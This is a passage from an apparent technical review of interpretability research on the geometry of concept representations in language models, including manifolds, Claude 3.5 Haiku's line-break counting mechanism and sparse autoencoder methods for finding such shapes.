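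They also predicted that sibling categories form the corners of a polytope, a solid with flat faces. They reported evidence for this geometry in Gemma and Llama 3, using more than 900 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. Their vectors come from the model's unembedding, which has one vector for each token the model can output. They first whitened these vectors, rescaling the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction.

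In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis with nonsense categories made of unrelated words. They found the same right angles and polytopes, even after replacing the trained unembedding with random numbers. They attribute the right angles to the whitening, which pushes token vectors towards being perpendicular, and to the Gemma model's 2,048 dimensions, in which random vectors are nearly perpendicular even without whitening. The polytopes appear because, in so many dimensions, a random point almost never lies inside the solid formed by a modest number of others, so nearly every category becomes a corner.

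The right angles can arise even when the categories are meaningless. For example, if three tokens have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a category's vector is the average of its members' vectors, then an invented parent category containing all three is at (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). If a child category contains only the first token, the child's vector minus the parent's is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), and the dot product of this difference with the parent is zero. This holds for any three words, because the child's members are also members of the parent.

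Kiho Park agreed in a reply that the original experiments "lacked sufficient baselines", and the team added several in a revised version of the paper. In one, they replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosines were then far from zero, so high dimensions alone do not explain the original result. Even if the child and parent vectors are nearly perpendicular, the difference between them is not perpendicular to the parent, because the parent is part of that difference. For example, with a parent at (1, 0) and an unrelated child at (0, 1), the difference is (−1, 1), and its cosine with the parent is −0.71.

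Shuffling the token vectors removed their meaning but kept the overlap between child and parent categories. The right angles remained, as expected from the three-token example. Park and colleagues then estimated each category from a separate random sample of 70% of its tokens, so that the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. The right angles disappeared for the shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. This is a convincing answer for the right angles in WordNet categories. The polytopes have no comparable defence, and in the reply Park presents them mainly as a consequence of how the paper defines its vectors.

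The right angles may not extend much further. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) applied Park and colleagues' method of estimating vectors to mathematical concepts such as groups and rings, and did not find right angles. This result limits the earlier finding but does not refute it, because Park and colleagues used the vectors of single tokens at the output, while Gangloff's concepts have names of several tokens and were defined by whole texts.

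Different shuffles test different things. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) describes maps that identified the right parent for 74 to 84% of the test examples. Accuracy fell below 2% when the researchers shuffled the parents in the test set. Because they reused maps fitted to the true hierarchy, this shows that the maps had learned the correct pairs, but not that an invented hierarchy would have been harder to fit. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) describes a more targeted control that keeps the same words and the same tree but swaps the words' positions. If the fit survived, it would depend on which words were present and not on how they were related.

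Even geometry that passes such tests may reflect only the vocabulary of the texts. Gangloff built a second set of concept vectors from word frequencies in the same texts instead of a language model's activations. These vectors reflected how closely mathematical concepts are related at least as well as the model's vectors did. Once Gangloff removed what word frequencies could explain, the model's vectors contained no further information about those relationships. However, a probe on the model's activations could determine whether a particular object is an instance of a given structure, which word frequencies could not.

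## A full case study: how Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a line

Labelled probing can show the shape of a representation without explaining how a model builds it or how later layers use it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025), Wes Gurnee and six colleagues at Anthropic traced curved representations through the entire computation that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial language models, uses to determine when to end a line of text.

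### The task

Much of the text that language models train on, such as source code, emails and court rulings, has lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict such text, a model must output a newline whenever the next word would not fit. The model receives only tokens, which don't indicate how many characters they contain, so it has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

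In the paper's main example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51 characters, so Haiku predicts a newline. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits, so Haiku writes it.

For systematic tests, the researchers took varied prose, removed its line breaks and wrapped it again at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

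### Ten latents and one curve

The researchers found the mechanism using a crosscoder they had trained with 10 million latents. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. For the "aluminum" prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents strengthen or weaken which others on the way to the output. Two latents active on the word "called" seemed to respond to the length of the line so far, one between about 35 and 55 characters and the other between about 45 and 65.

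Averaging every latent's activity at each character count revealed ten latents whose activity rises and falls smoothly as the count increases. Together they cover counts from 1 to 150. Their ranges overlap, so two latents are active for most counts, and the ranges get wider as the count grows.

This pattern suggested that the latents were approximating a curve. To see the curve directly, the researchers averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each of the 150 character counts. Six principal components explained 95% of the variance in these averages, and the first three showed a helix-like curve. Reconstructing the activations from the ten latents alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' directions.

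An ordinary linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which could easily have convinced a researcher, wrongly, that Haiku keeps the count on a straight line. Haiku's count is also not exact. Probes that chose among the 150 possible values were typically off by about five characters.

### How attention heads build the count

An attention head moves information between tokens in a transformer. For the current token, it gives each earlier token a weight, takes a weighted average of their activations, applies a linear map and adds the result to the residual stream.

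Haiku's token embeddings represent the length of each token on a small, separate curve. Five heads in the first layer turn these lengths into a rough character count. Each head attends to the previous newline early in a line and later spreads its attention over recent tokens, but the heads switch at different points. One of them attends to the newline for about the first four tokens, while its output points towards counts of 5 to 20 characters. After about eight tokens it no longer attends to the newline, and its output points towards 40 characters, roughly the length of eight average tokens. It then adjusts this estimate up or down if the tokens it attends to are unusually long or short.

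Adding the outputs of the five heads gives an estimate of the count with an R² of 0.93. Using eleven heads from the first two layers raises the R² to 0.97. On average, each first-layer head's output lies almost on a straight ray, and the curve appears only in the sum. A head can only average and linearly transform its inputs, so it can't add much curvature beyond what they already have.

### Why the curve has ripples

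Gurnee and colleagues argue that neither a single line nor 150 perpendicular directions, one for each value, would work well for representing the count in Haiku. On a line, neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to survive noise, so if count 1 is one unit from zero, count 150 has to be 150 units away. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard length before each layer uses them, which would remove much of the difference between points on the line. Giving each count its own direction would leave fewer dimensions for other features. It would also make 42 as different from 43 as from 142, so a small counting error would change the representation as much as a large one.

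A curve through a few dimensions is a compromise that can keep all its points about equally far from zero, with nearby counts close together and distant ones well separated. Extra bends move neighbouring counts further apart, as Olah had suspected.

To show where the ripples come from, the researchers considered a loop of points in which each point is similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. This loop is easy to build in 150 dimensions, but its best approximation in five dimensions has ripples. As the distance from a point on the approximate loop grows, the cosine similarity falls below zero and then rises above it again, a pattern the researchers call ringing. Haiku's averages, probes and latents all show this pattern. The researchers also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracting its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelling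 the rest. The points settled into a rippled loop.

These models show that ripples are the best solution to a particular packing problem, but not that training solved that problem. Karkada and colleagues' derivation of ripples from word statistics does not directly apply here, because no word means "42 characters into the line".

Packing also can't fully explain Haiku's curve. A linear map can slide the curve along itself, moving the point for each count to the point for a slightly larger count. The tightly bent curves from the simulation don't generally allow this, but curves made of regular waves do. Waves also fit Haiku's curve well, explaining at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components.

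### Rotating one curve against another

Haiku uses this property to detect the end of the line. At each newline, a second curve represents the width of the line that just ended. The two curves are poorly aligned in the residual stream, where the cosine between a count probe and a width probe never exceeds about 0.25.

An attention head computes how much weight to give an earlier token by applying one linear map to the current token's activation and another to the earlier token's, then taking the dot product of the results. Some of Haiku's heads, called boundary heads, have maps that rotate the two curves into line with a small offset. After these maps, the cosine between the count and the width is close to 1 when the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends to the previous newline when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width is. A randomly chosen head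 from the same layer showed almost no such structure.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why this needs a curve. Suppose each character is 2° of a circle, so that a count of i lies at 2i° and a width of k at 2k°. If the head turns the count by another 16°, the dot product is

cos(2(i + 8 − k)°),

which is largest when exactly 8 characters remain. On a straight line, the dot product would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing as the line gets longer and has no peak near the edge.

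The circle's peak is broad, since the score is still 0.94 when 18 characters remain. Averaging it with a second wave that goes round five times as fast lowers that score to 0.38, so these ripples make the head more precise. They also cause ringing, in which the score drops to about −0.1 at 18 characters from the target and rises back to about 0.65 at 36. Attention weights grow exponentially with the scores, so these weaker matches have little effect.

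A single boundary head cannot measure the remaining space. The first head the researchers examined gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, and after finding it they correctly predicted that there would have to be others. Haiku combines about three heads with different offsets, each most sensitive over a different range. Their summed output follows a two-dimensional curve on which the values are evenly spaced.

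### The decision to break the line

About 90% of the way through the model, Haiku represents the characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Each representation forms a curve that bends only moderately. If the curves were straight, r characters remaining and a next word of length w would give the point (r, w), and w − r would be positive exactly when the word doesn't fit. In the example, r is 8. Counting the space before the word, w is 9 for "aluminum", so w − r is 1 and the word doesn't fit. For "tin", w is 4, so w − r is −4 and the word fits.

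The researchers used average activations in three dimensions to find a flat boundary of this kind, then tested it on real text. It separated the places where a newline was due from those where it wasn't with an AUC of 0.91 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). Some of the errors arise because Haiku sometimes predicts the next word incorrectly.

### Ablation, patching and visual illusions

To test whether Haiku uses the count, the researchers set the activation to zero within the curve's subspace at one early layer. This greatly worsened Haiku's predictions where the next token was a newline and had little effect on its other predictions. If other features had shared the subspace, those predictions could also have worsened. The researchers thought such sharing unlikely because nearly every token has a character count, so the subspace is almost always in use.

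They also changed the count itself. At the end of the "aluminum" prompt, they replaced the activation x with

x − μ₄₂ + μ_c,

where μ₄₂ is the average activation at the true count of 42 and μ_c is the average at another count c. Restricting the change to six dimensions was enough to alter whether Haiku broke the line. A similar swap in the two-dimensional subspace for characters remaining also worked. These changes are of a natural size, unlike the hundredfold steering in Modell's experiment on release dates. A swap only replaces one point with another, so it can't show that the shape between the points matters. The evidence for that comes from the boundary heads' weights.

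Another test used the mechanism to predict a mistake. Some of the heads involved in counting normally attend from one newline to the previous one. The researchers noticed that in git diffs, which record changes to code, these heads also attend to the marker "@@". When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it there too, and Haiku no longer predicted the newline properly.

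The researchers then tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a newline somewhat but left it as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the newline prediction were mostly pieces of code or delimiters, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more. "@@" also misled Haiku when a prompt asked directly which of two lines was shorter. The researchers compare these effects to visual illusions, in which misleading context changes how long a line appears.

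### The same curve in open models

Outside researchers cannot inspect Haiku's activations, but they have looked for the curve in models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) covers the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Most of the models had a smooth curve for the count, but linear probes were less accurate than in Haiku. The probes' best R² was 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.36 in GPT-2, and they never performed best in either of a model's first two layers.

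Larger models were not always better at the task. GPT-2 XL predicted 20% of the newlines correctly, while Pythia 410M, a much smaller model, predicted 64%. T-Tech suggests that exposure to formatted text in training explains the difference.

In every model except GPT-2, three components explained at least 94% of the variance of the averages, and the helix was clearest in those three. The difference from Haiku's six dimensions may be partly due to the data. All the lines had a limit of 150 characters, so the character count also determined how many characters remained, and the same curve could represent either.

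Todd, Haklay and colleagues (*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, 2026) confirmed that Llama 3.1 8B depends on its version of the curve. Removing the three main dimensions at layer 5 sharply increased its errors in placing newlines, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then trained small additions to the model's weights to bring the activations closer to an ideal helix, without training on the output. This reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on newlines reduced it to 4.6 but hardly changed the helix.

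Copying the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. The helix therefore helped as a training target, but most of the improvement came from changes outside the three dimensions Todd and colleagues used to describe it.

### A comparison that does not use the curve

The mechanism in Haiku does not extend to every comparison of two quantities. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, asked Qwen2.5 7B for the larger of two two-digit numbers. The model's representations of the numbers lay on a curve, but changing an activation along a single straight direction often changed the model's answer. One attention head copies the first number's magnitude to the second number's token, where the two lie along nearly perpendicular directions. Six neurons in the next step respond to limited ranges of the numbers or compare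 them within those ranges, and six in the following layer combine the results into a general answer.

Positions on a line are enough to tell which of two numbers is larger, but a boundary head has to detect a particular difference, such as 8, and the dot product of two positions on a line doesn't peak at that difference. Haiku's final decision also depends on which quantity is larger, and at that stage its geometry is closer to Qwen's. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* contrasts a "crystal-like" view, in which a computation uses the manifold as a whole, with a "clay-like" view, in which different operations use different parts of it. The boundary heads fit the first view and Qwen's comparison fits the second, so researchers can't assume either view for a new task.

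### Two descriptions and the complexity tax

The ten latents and the curve describe the same representation. The count can be expressed either by which latents are active and how strongly, or by a position along the curve. A boundary head's computation can likewise be described as a set of interactions between individual latents or as a rotation. With ten latents for the count and, say, ten for the width, the description based on interactions could need a hundred interaction strengths for a single head.

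Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax". They think a description in terms of latents may well be true, and is valuable because an automatic method can produce it, but can be much more complicated than the computation it describes. Finding the curve removed some of this complexity, but they had only the latents for the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as working out that element 13 is aluminum.

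The crosscoders also provide some evidence on whether larger dictionaries keep dividing a manifold more finely. Three dictionaries of different sizes had latents with very similar ranges along the curve. Some latents did split, but by line width. Of three latents active between about 20 and 45 characters, one responded at all widths, one mainly in wide lines and one mainly near the edge. This suggests that larger dictionaries don't keep dividing the character-count curve more finely, but the result may not hold for other curves or models.

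### What the study took

The researchers first tried probes and patching without looking at the attribution graph, and made little progress. They had not separated the character count from the line width, so they trained probes for quantities that Haiku does not represent cleanly. They also did not expect the width to be represented only at newlines, and their probes assumed that the representation was a straight line.

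The latents helped the researchers decide what to look for, but dozens of them seemed to be vaguely about newlines, and reading the texts that activated them did not reveal how they differed. Their roles became clear only when the researchers measured them on text with known character counts and line widths. T-Tech found a similar problem in open models, where automatically generated descriptions of latents sounded plausible but often missed their role in counting.

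The character count was a favourable case for such measurements. It is a whole number that a program can calculate for any token, and rewrapping the text changes it. Nearly every token provides an example. The researchers think the mechanism may be so clean because line-breaking is common in training data and Haiku does it well. They still left parts of it unexplained, including how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles words made of more than one token.

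Gurnee and colleagues describe the geometric approach as "expensive in researcher time and potentially limited in scope", because it becomes difficult when nobody knows how to parametrise the concept. Modell proposes the Manifold Probe as a way to discover mechanisms such as counting, but a researcher would still have to label the right quantity, and the first attempt on Haiku went wrong at that step. Gurnee and colleagues call their result an "existence proof more than a general recipe" and ask for methods that detect manifolds without labels, which Bhalla and colleagues have since tried to provide.

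## Searching large models for manifolds without labels

To find manifolds without labels, researchers need a way to tell from a model's activations which directions belong to the same manifold. A trained SAE is a natural starting point because it has already split the activations into thousands of latents, which researchers then need to sort into groups.

### Clustering latents by direction

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle this way in 2024. They reasoned that a large SAE will use many latents for a two-dimensional feature. These latents must all lie in the feature's plane, so many will point in similar directions, and clustering them by cosine similarity should put them in one group. To see what a cluster represented, they ran activations through the SAE, set every latent outside the cluster to zero and plotted the reconstructed activations. On artificial data with two circles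 in perpendicular planes, this method recovered both circles almost exactly.

In GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 latents from one layer into 1,000 clusters and looked at roughly 500 of them. The most interesting were the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. Their SAE for one layer of Mistral 7B, a larger language model, had 65,536 latents, too many for the same algorithm. They instead linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a cosine below 0.5 and treated each connected group as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the 2,700 clusters and found the days and months again, but no other clear case.

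Engels and colleagues also turned their definition of an irreducible feature into two scores calculated from a two-dimensional plot. The first tests whether the feature splits into independent parts. It is the smallest mutual information between the axes found when the plot is rotated through 1,000 angles. Mutual information measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other. The second score is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow straight band. If two equally common features are never active together, the points lie on two lines, and a band along either line contains at least half of them. On a circle, the best band contains about a fifth.

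One combination of these scores ranked the clusters for days, months and years 9th, 28th and 15th among the 1,000 clusters in GPT-2. Another ranked the months cluster 105th. The scores can shorten the list of candidates, but someone still has to look through it.

### Calculating with the weekday circle

The circles also affect what the models do. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday problems correctly and Llama answered 29. On similar problems with months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143.

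The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day or month to another position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month. GPT-2 also has the circles but solved only 8 of the weekday problems and 10 of the month problems, so a model can represent a concept on a clean circle without being able to calculate with it.

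In most of these interventions, a probe trained on labelled examples located the circle. At layer 8 of Mistral, the plane found by clustering worked nearly as well as the probe. When Engels and colleagues reused both at layer 6, the clustered plane still worked but the probe had almost no effect. This is some evidence for unlabelled search, although it comes from a single concept.

Mistral also has representations between the days. The activation for "very late on Monday" is closer to Tuesday than the one for "very early on Monday", and the one for "weekend" is between Saturday and Sunday. Olah had suggested that intermediate times like these would be evidence for a continuous shape.

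### Why similar directions are a poor guide

Engels and colleagues did not know why they found so few multi-dimensional features. They might have failed to recognise some, or the clustering might have missed them. Most such features might have more than two dimensions, or there might be few to find.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that latents on the same manifold need not have similar directions, so a search based on cosine similarity can miss them. The weekday circle is an easy case for such a search. If an SAE has one latent for each day, neighbouring latents have a cosine of 0.62, so a cut-off of 0.5 links each day to the next around the whole circle. Monday and Thursday therefore end up in the same cluster even though their directions are almost opposite.

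But if the SAE covered the circle with four latents a quarter turn apart, neighbours would have a cosine of zero and none would be linked. Two perpendicular latents that spanned the plane, as in ideal capture, would not be linked either. Lowering the cut-off would not help, because Engels and colleagues found that this merged all the latents into one cluster.

### Dilution in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues first examined how SAEs represent manifolds that researchers can already identify. They collected activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for nine concepts, including temperature, age, colour, day of the week, year and text formality. For most concepts, they filled in a template sentence, such as one giving the temperature outside. Plots of the activations showed a circle for days, a helix for years and a bowl-like surface for colours.

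They also tested whether moving along these shapes changes the model's output. For temperature, they averaged the activations within successive temperature ranges, then shifted the activation for one prompt in small steps from each average to the next. The probabilities of words such as "freezing", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly. Similar steering worked for other concepts, including days and colours. This is good evidence that position along the shape affects the output. Showing that the curve matters too would require testing a straight path from the coldest point to the hottest.

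The researchers then trained standard, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, on 500 million tokens of text. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of for each token. Matryoshka arranges latents in nested groups so that the smaller groups must also reconstruct the activation. The paper lists 25 SAEs, and the main analysis used only the 16 that explained more than 85% of the variance.

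Bhalla and colleagues scored these SAEs with the capture test from their synthetic benchmark, raising the number of latents allowed to contribute. Averaged over all manifolds and designs, reconstruction kept improving until the number of latents was well above the manifolds' embedding dimensions, then levelled off. The researchers concluded that the SAEs were in the dilution regime, with each manifold spread over many overlapping latents.

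This test is less exact in Llama than on synthetic data, because the researchers had only whole activations from prompts that varied mainly in one concept. For example, the prompts about days also varied the time of day, so some of the extra latents may reconstruct the time. The true embedding dimensions are also uncertain, because the curves may have ripples in further dimensions. The result is strong evidence against compact capture, but it does not precisely measure the redundancy.

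Plots of individual latents give more direct evidence of tiling. Bhalla and colleagues plotted each latent's activity against the concept's value, which neuroscientists call a tuning curve. Many latents were active over a limited range, where their activity rose and fell smoothly and overlapped with other latents' activity. The days of the week had separate latents, and the boundaries between them depended on the SAE design. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while standard SAEs used flat boundaries, as expected from Hindupur and colleagues' analysis.

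Years were more complicated. Most of the SAEs had some latents that were active once every ten years, representing the last digit, and others that carried information about the decade. A latent for years ending in 5 covers many separate pieces of the curve, so even a perfect list of local patches would miss it. Llama's tokenization may be part of the reason. It splits 1975 into "197" and "5", and the researchers recorded the activation at the last token, which is just the final digit.

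### Finding groups from which latents are active together

Since direction is a poor guide, Bhalla and colleagues looked at when the latents are active. Two latents that span the same circle should often be active together, while two latents for different days should almost never be. Both patterns would be unexpected in unrelated latents. But simple correlations are hard to interpret, because two latents can be correlated only because each is related to a third. For example, latents for "snow" and "gifts" might both tend to be active alongside one for "December" and have no other connection.

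To separate direct links from indirect ones, the researchers used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They recorded each latent as sᵢ = 1 if it was active and −1 if it was not, and modelled the probability of a whole pattern of activity as

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between latents i and j. If all other latents stay the same, the odds that i is active are e^(4Jᵢⱼ) times as high when j is active as when it is not. A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7, a coupling of −0.5 divides them by about 7, and a coupling of zero means that the two latents are independent once the others are known. In the example, "snow" and "gifts" would have a coupling of zero.

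The signs of the couplings should then reveal how an SAE represents a manifold:

| Regime | Number of latents in the group | Couplings within the group |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | About the embedding dimension | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Far more | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Far more | A mixture of positive and negative |

After fitting the couplings, Bhalla and colleagues used an algorithm to group strongly coupled latents, ignoring the signs of the couplings. They then checked whether a few dimensions accounted for most of the variation in each group's activity, as they would if the group represented a low-dimensional shape.

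Captured and shattered manifolds should produce clear groups, but diluted ones should not, because their latents form overlapping subgroups with mixed couplings. According to the researchers' own analysis, SAEs trained on Llama are in the diluted regime, so the groups should be least clear where people most need the method.

### Nine latents and one new manifold

The researchers compared the Ising couplings with four other measures of similarity on three known concepts (colours, days and temperature). They used labels to choose the three most relevant latents for each concept, then checked whether each measure linked latents of the same concept more strongly than the rest. Cosine similarity and ordinary correlation failed to separate the concepts. The Ising couplings separated them clearly, but so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is.

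Nine latents form only 36 pairs, 9 of which are between latents from the same concept. The test suggests that patterns of activity are more informative than directions, but it is too small to show that the Ising model is worth its extra complexity. It also started from latents already selected using labels, while a search without labels has to find them among tens of thousands.

Bhalla and colleagues tried such a search on a BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents. It produced separate groups for temperature, colours and political bias, which they had already studied with labels. It also produced an unanticipated group representing the degree of uncertainty in scientific contexts, such as measurement error and imprecision. Their steering experiments did not include this group, so whether Llama uses its geometry is unknown.

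The new manifold shows that the method can suggest a concept nobody had searched for, but one example can't show how many of the other groups are real or how many manifolds the search missed. The researchers describe this kind of analysis as "a workaround, not a solution", mainly because many latents respond to more than one concept. For example, a latent active for both warm colours and high temperatures would be coupled to both the colour and temperature groups, and could cause the algorithm to merge them.

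Concepts that merely occur together can also be grouped by mistake. The Ising model can remove an indirect link only if some latent represents what connects the two concepts. If the SAE had no latent for "December", the link between "snow" and "gifts" would look direct. Some direct links also don't come from a shared manifold. The latents for "New" and "York" might be strongly coupled because the words form a name. The check for low-dimensional structure may remove some of these groups, but two ordinary features that often occur together also fill a low-dimensional space, so they could pass.

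Shattering would also be very hard to detect for rare concepts, which are the ones researchers are least likely to have labels for. With 64 of 32,768 latents active at a time, the average latent is active on about 0.2% of tokens, and two unrelated latents would both be active about once in 260,000 tokens. A few million tokens are therefore enough to notice if two such latents are never active together. But if each latent is active only once in 100,000 tokens, both would be active by chance about once in 10 billion tokens. Never seeing them active together in a sample of a billion tokens would then be almost no evidence that they are related.

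### Latents that change from one run to the next

The groups also depend on which SAE a researcher trains. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, trained on the same data from different random starting points, shared only about 30% of their latents.

Manifolds could partly explain why different SAEs learn different latents. Four latents can cover a circle from any starting angle, so two SAEs may represent the same circle equally well with different latents. Bhalla and colleagues found some support for this when they compared SAEs of different designs. The latents' directions and their activity on random text matched poorly across SAEs, but on inputs from a particular manifold, the arrangement of the points was much more similar.

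In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the question on a larger scale by training 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each from a different random start. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other SAEs contained a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the SAEs, but most latents reappeared in either almost every run or almost none.

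The unstable latents were less frequent, and more of them responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing a group of them harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable latents. But they were not random noise, because the unstable latents from one run occupied nearly the same subspace as those from another. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one SAE did almost as well on a different SAE.

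This fits the idea that SAEs divide the same region in different ways, but the region is very large. The unstable latents spanned the equivalent of 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, or roughly 450 to 500 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. A subspace of that size could contain hundreds of separate manifolds or none. The finding shows that the instability has some structure, but it doesn't identify any particular shape.

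Combining latents from several SAE runs may give a better set to search for manifolds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from independent SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After some further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. But selecting for stability might remove latents that tile a manifold. If an SAE can tile a circle from any starting angle, the latents that tile it are among those least likely to reappear across runs.

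### One direction that dominates the rest

Some instability comes from massive activations, which don't involve curvature. These are enormous values that a few tokens have in a few dimensions, and they occur in many language models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, the largest being Llama 3.1 70B.

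One latent is enough to represent this direction, but an SAE can also combine several. Suppose the activation is (10, 0). A latent pointing along (1, 0) reconstructs it with a strength of 10. Latents along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with a strength of 6.25, reconstruct it equally well because their sideways parts cancel. In thousands of dimensions, the sideways parts can point almost anywhere, so each training run finds a different set of latents. Delisle and Tan call these latents tiles.

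Tiles made up about 1% of the latents, but many of them looked extremely important. Removing one of the two latents in the example leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, so the reconstruction becomes (5, 0.6 × 6.25) or (5, −0.6 × 6.25) instead of (10, 0). In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no match in another run.

The tiles represent a straight line, but a search for manifolds could mistake them for the latents of a diluted manifold. Like those latents, they are active together on the same few tokens, differ from run to run and jointly represent something that none of them represents alone. The 593 latents that an ordinary SAE for GPT-2 small used for a single direction may be a related case.

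The dominant direction also makes reconstruction scores misleading. If it holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the remaining variance ≈ unexplained share of all variance ÷ (1 − w).

Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Bhalla and colleagues chose their SAEs using a reconstruction threshold, which could miss the same problem, but a single direction can't have dominated their data to the extent that it dominated Delisle and Tan's data for Llama 3.1 8B. There, the dominant direction held 97% of the variance, mostly because of the first token of each text, so an SAE that reconstructed such a direction well would explain at least 97%. Almost all the SAEs in Bhalla and colleagues' main analysis explained between 85%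 and 89%.

Delisle and Tan found a fairly simple remedy, which was to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. A penalty on the latents' strengths also helped, because a single aligned latent needs less total strength than several tiles (10 instead of 12.5 in the example). Neither change makes SAEs stable in general. With the dominant direction removed, only 44–68% of all latents had a match in another run, so most of the instability must come from something else.

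### Benchmarks that cannot see a manifold

New SAE designs might handle manifolds better, but researchers need a reliable way to recognise an improvement. The standard test suite, SAEBench, uses several indirect measures of quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of its tests by repeating them with different random seeds, tracking their scores during training and applying some of them to synthetic data with known features.

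Two of the tests, which remove the latents most closely tied to a concept and measure the effect on probes, failed badly. With 500 latents removed, scores on both tests fell as training progressed, as if training made an SAE worse. Spurious Correlation Removal, one of the two, also scored a perfect SAE on synthetic data below 11 of 35 imperfect ones, even at its usual setting of 10 latents.

The most reliable test uses 113 datasets to measure how well a probe can recognise a concept from only a few latents. Even this test was poor at separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each and calculated 34 scores. Only seven scores showed differences between the variants beyond the random variation between runs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. A researcher who trained each variant once could easily choose one that scored best only because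 of its random seed.

Even if these tests were perfectly reliable, they would not detect whether an SAE had kept a manifold together. An SAE with a separate latent for each weekday would do very well on a probing test for mentions of Monday, because one latent gives the answer. An SAE that captured the circle with a few shared latents might need all of them, so an SAE that shattered the circle could score higher. Chanin's synthetic data has the same limitation, since each of its 16,384 true features is a single direction.

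### Learning regions and subspaces directly

Some researchers have stopped trying to reassemble shapes from individual latents and instead train tools whose basic units have several dimensions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use an older statistical method called a mixture of factor analyzers. It divides activation space into regions and describes an activation x in region k as

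x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

where μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are directions in which activations in that region tend to vary, and z gives the position along them. The method learns the regions and their directions together, without labels.

Shafran and colleagues trained versions with up to 32,000 regions of ten dimensions each on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts. Others covered a whole theme, such as films, with directions that separated genres. Steering the models towards a region's centre worked better than steering with SAE latents in most tests. The method also outperformed a strong supervised baseline on five of eight tasks of finding where a model represents a given piece of information.

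These are practical advantages, but the grouping problem remains. Broad concepts such as emotions were still tiled by several neighbouring regions, though the tiles were larger, so a researcher still has to work out which regions form one shape.

The method also describes an activation mainly by the region it belongs to, so it has the same difficulty with sums of concepts as the point-based SAEs. If the ten directions in each region can't represent all the other concepts in a text, the number of regions has to grow with the number of concept combinations. When Bhalla and colleagues tried a mixture of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B, it explained only about 55% of the variance.

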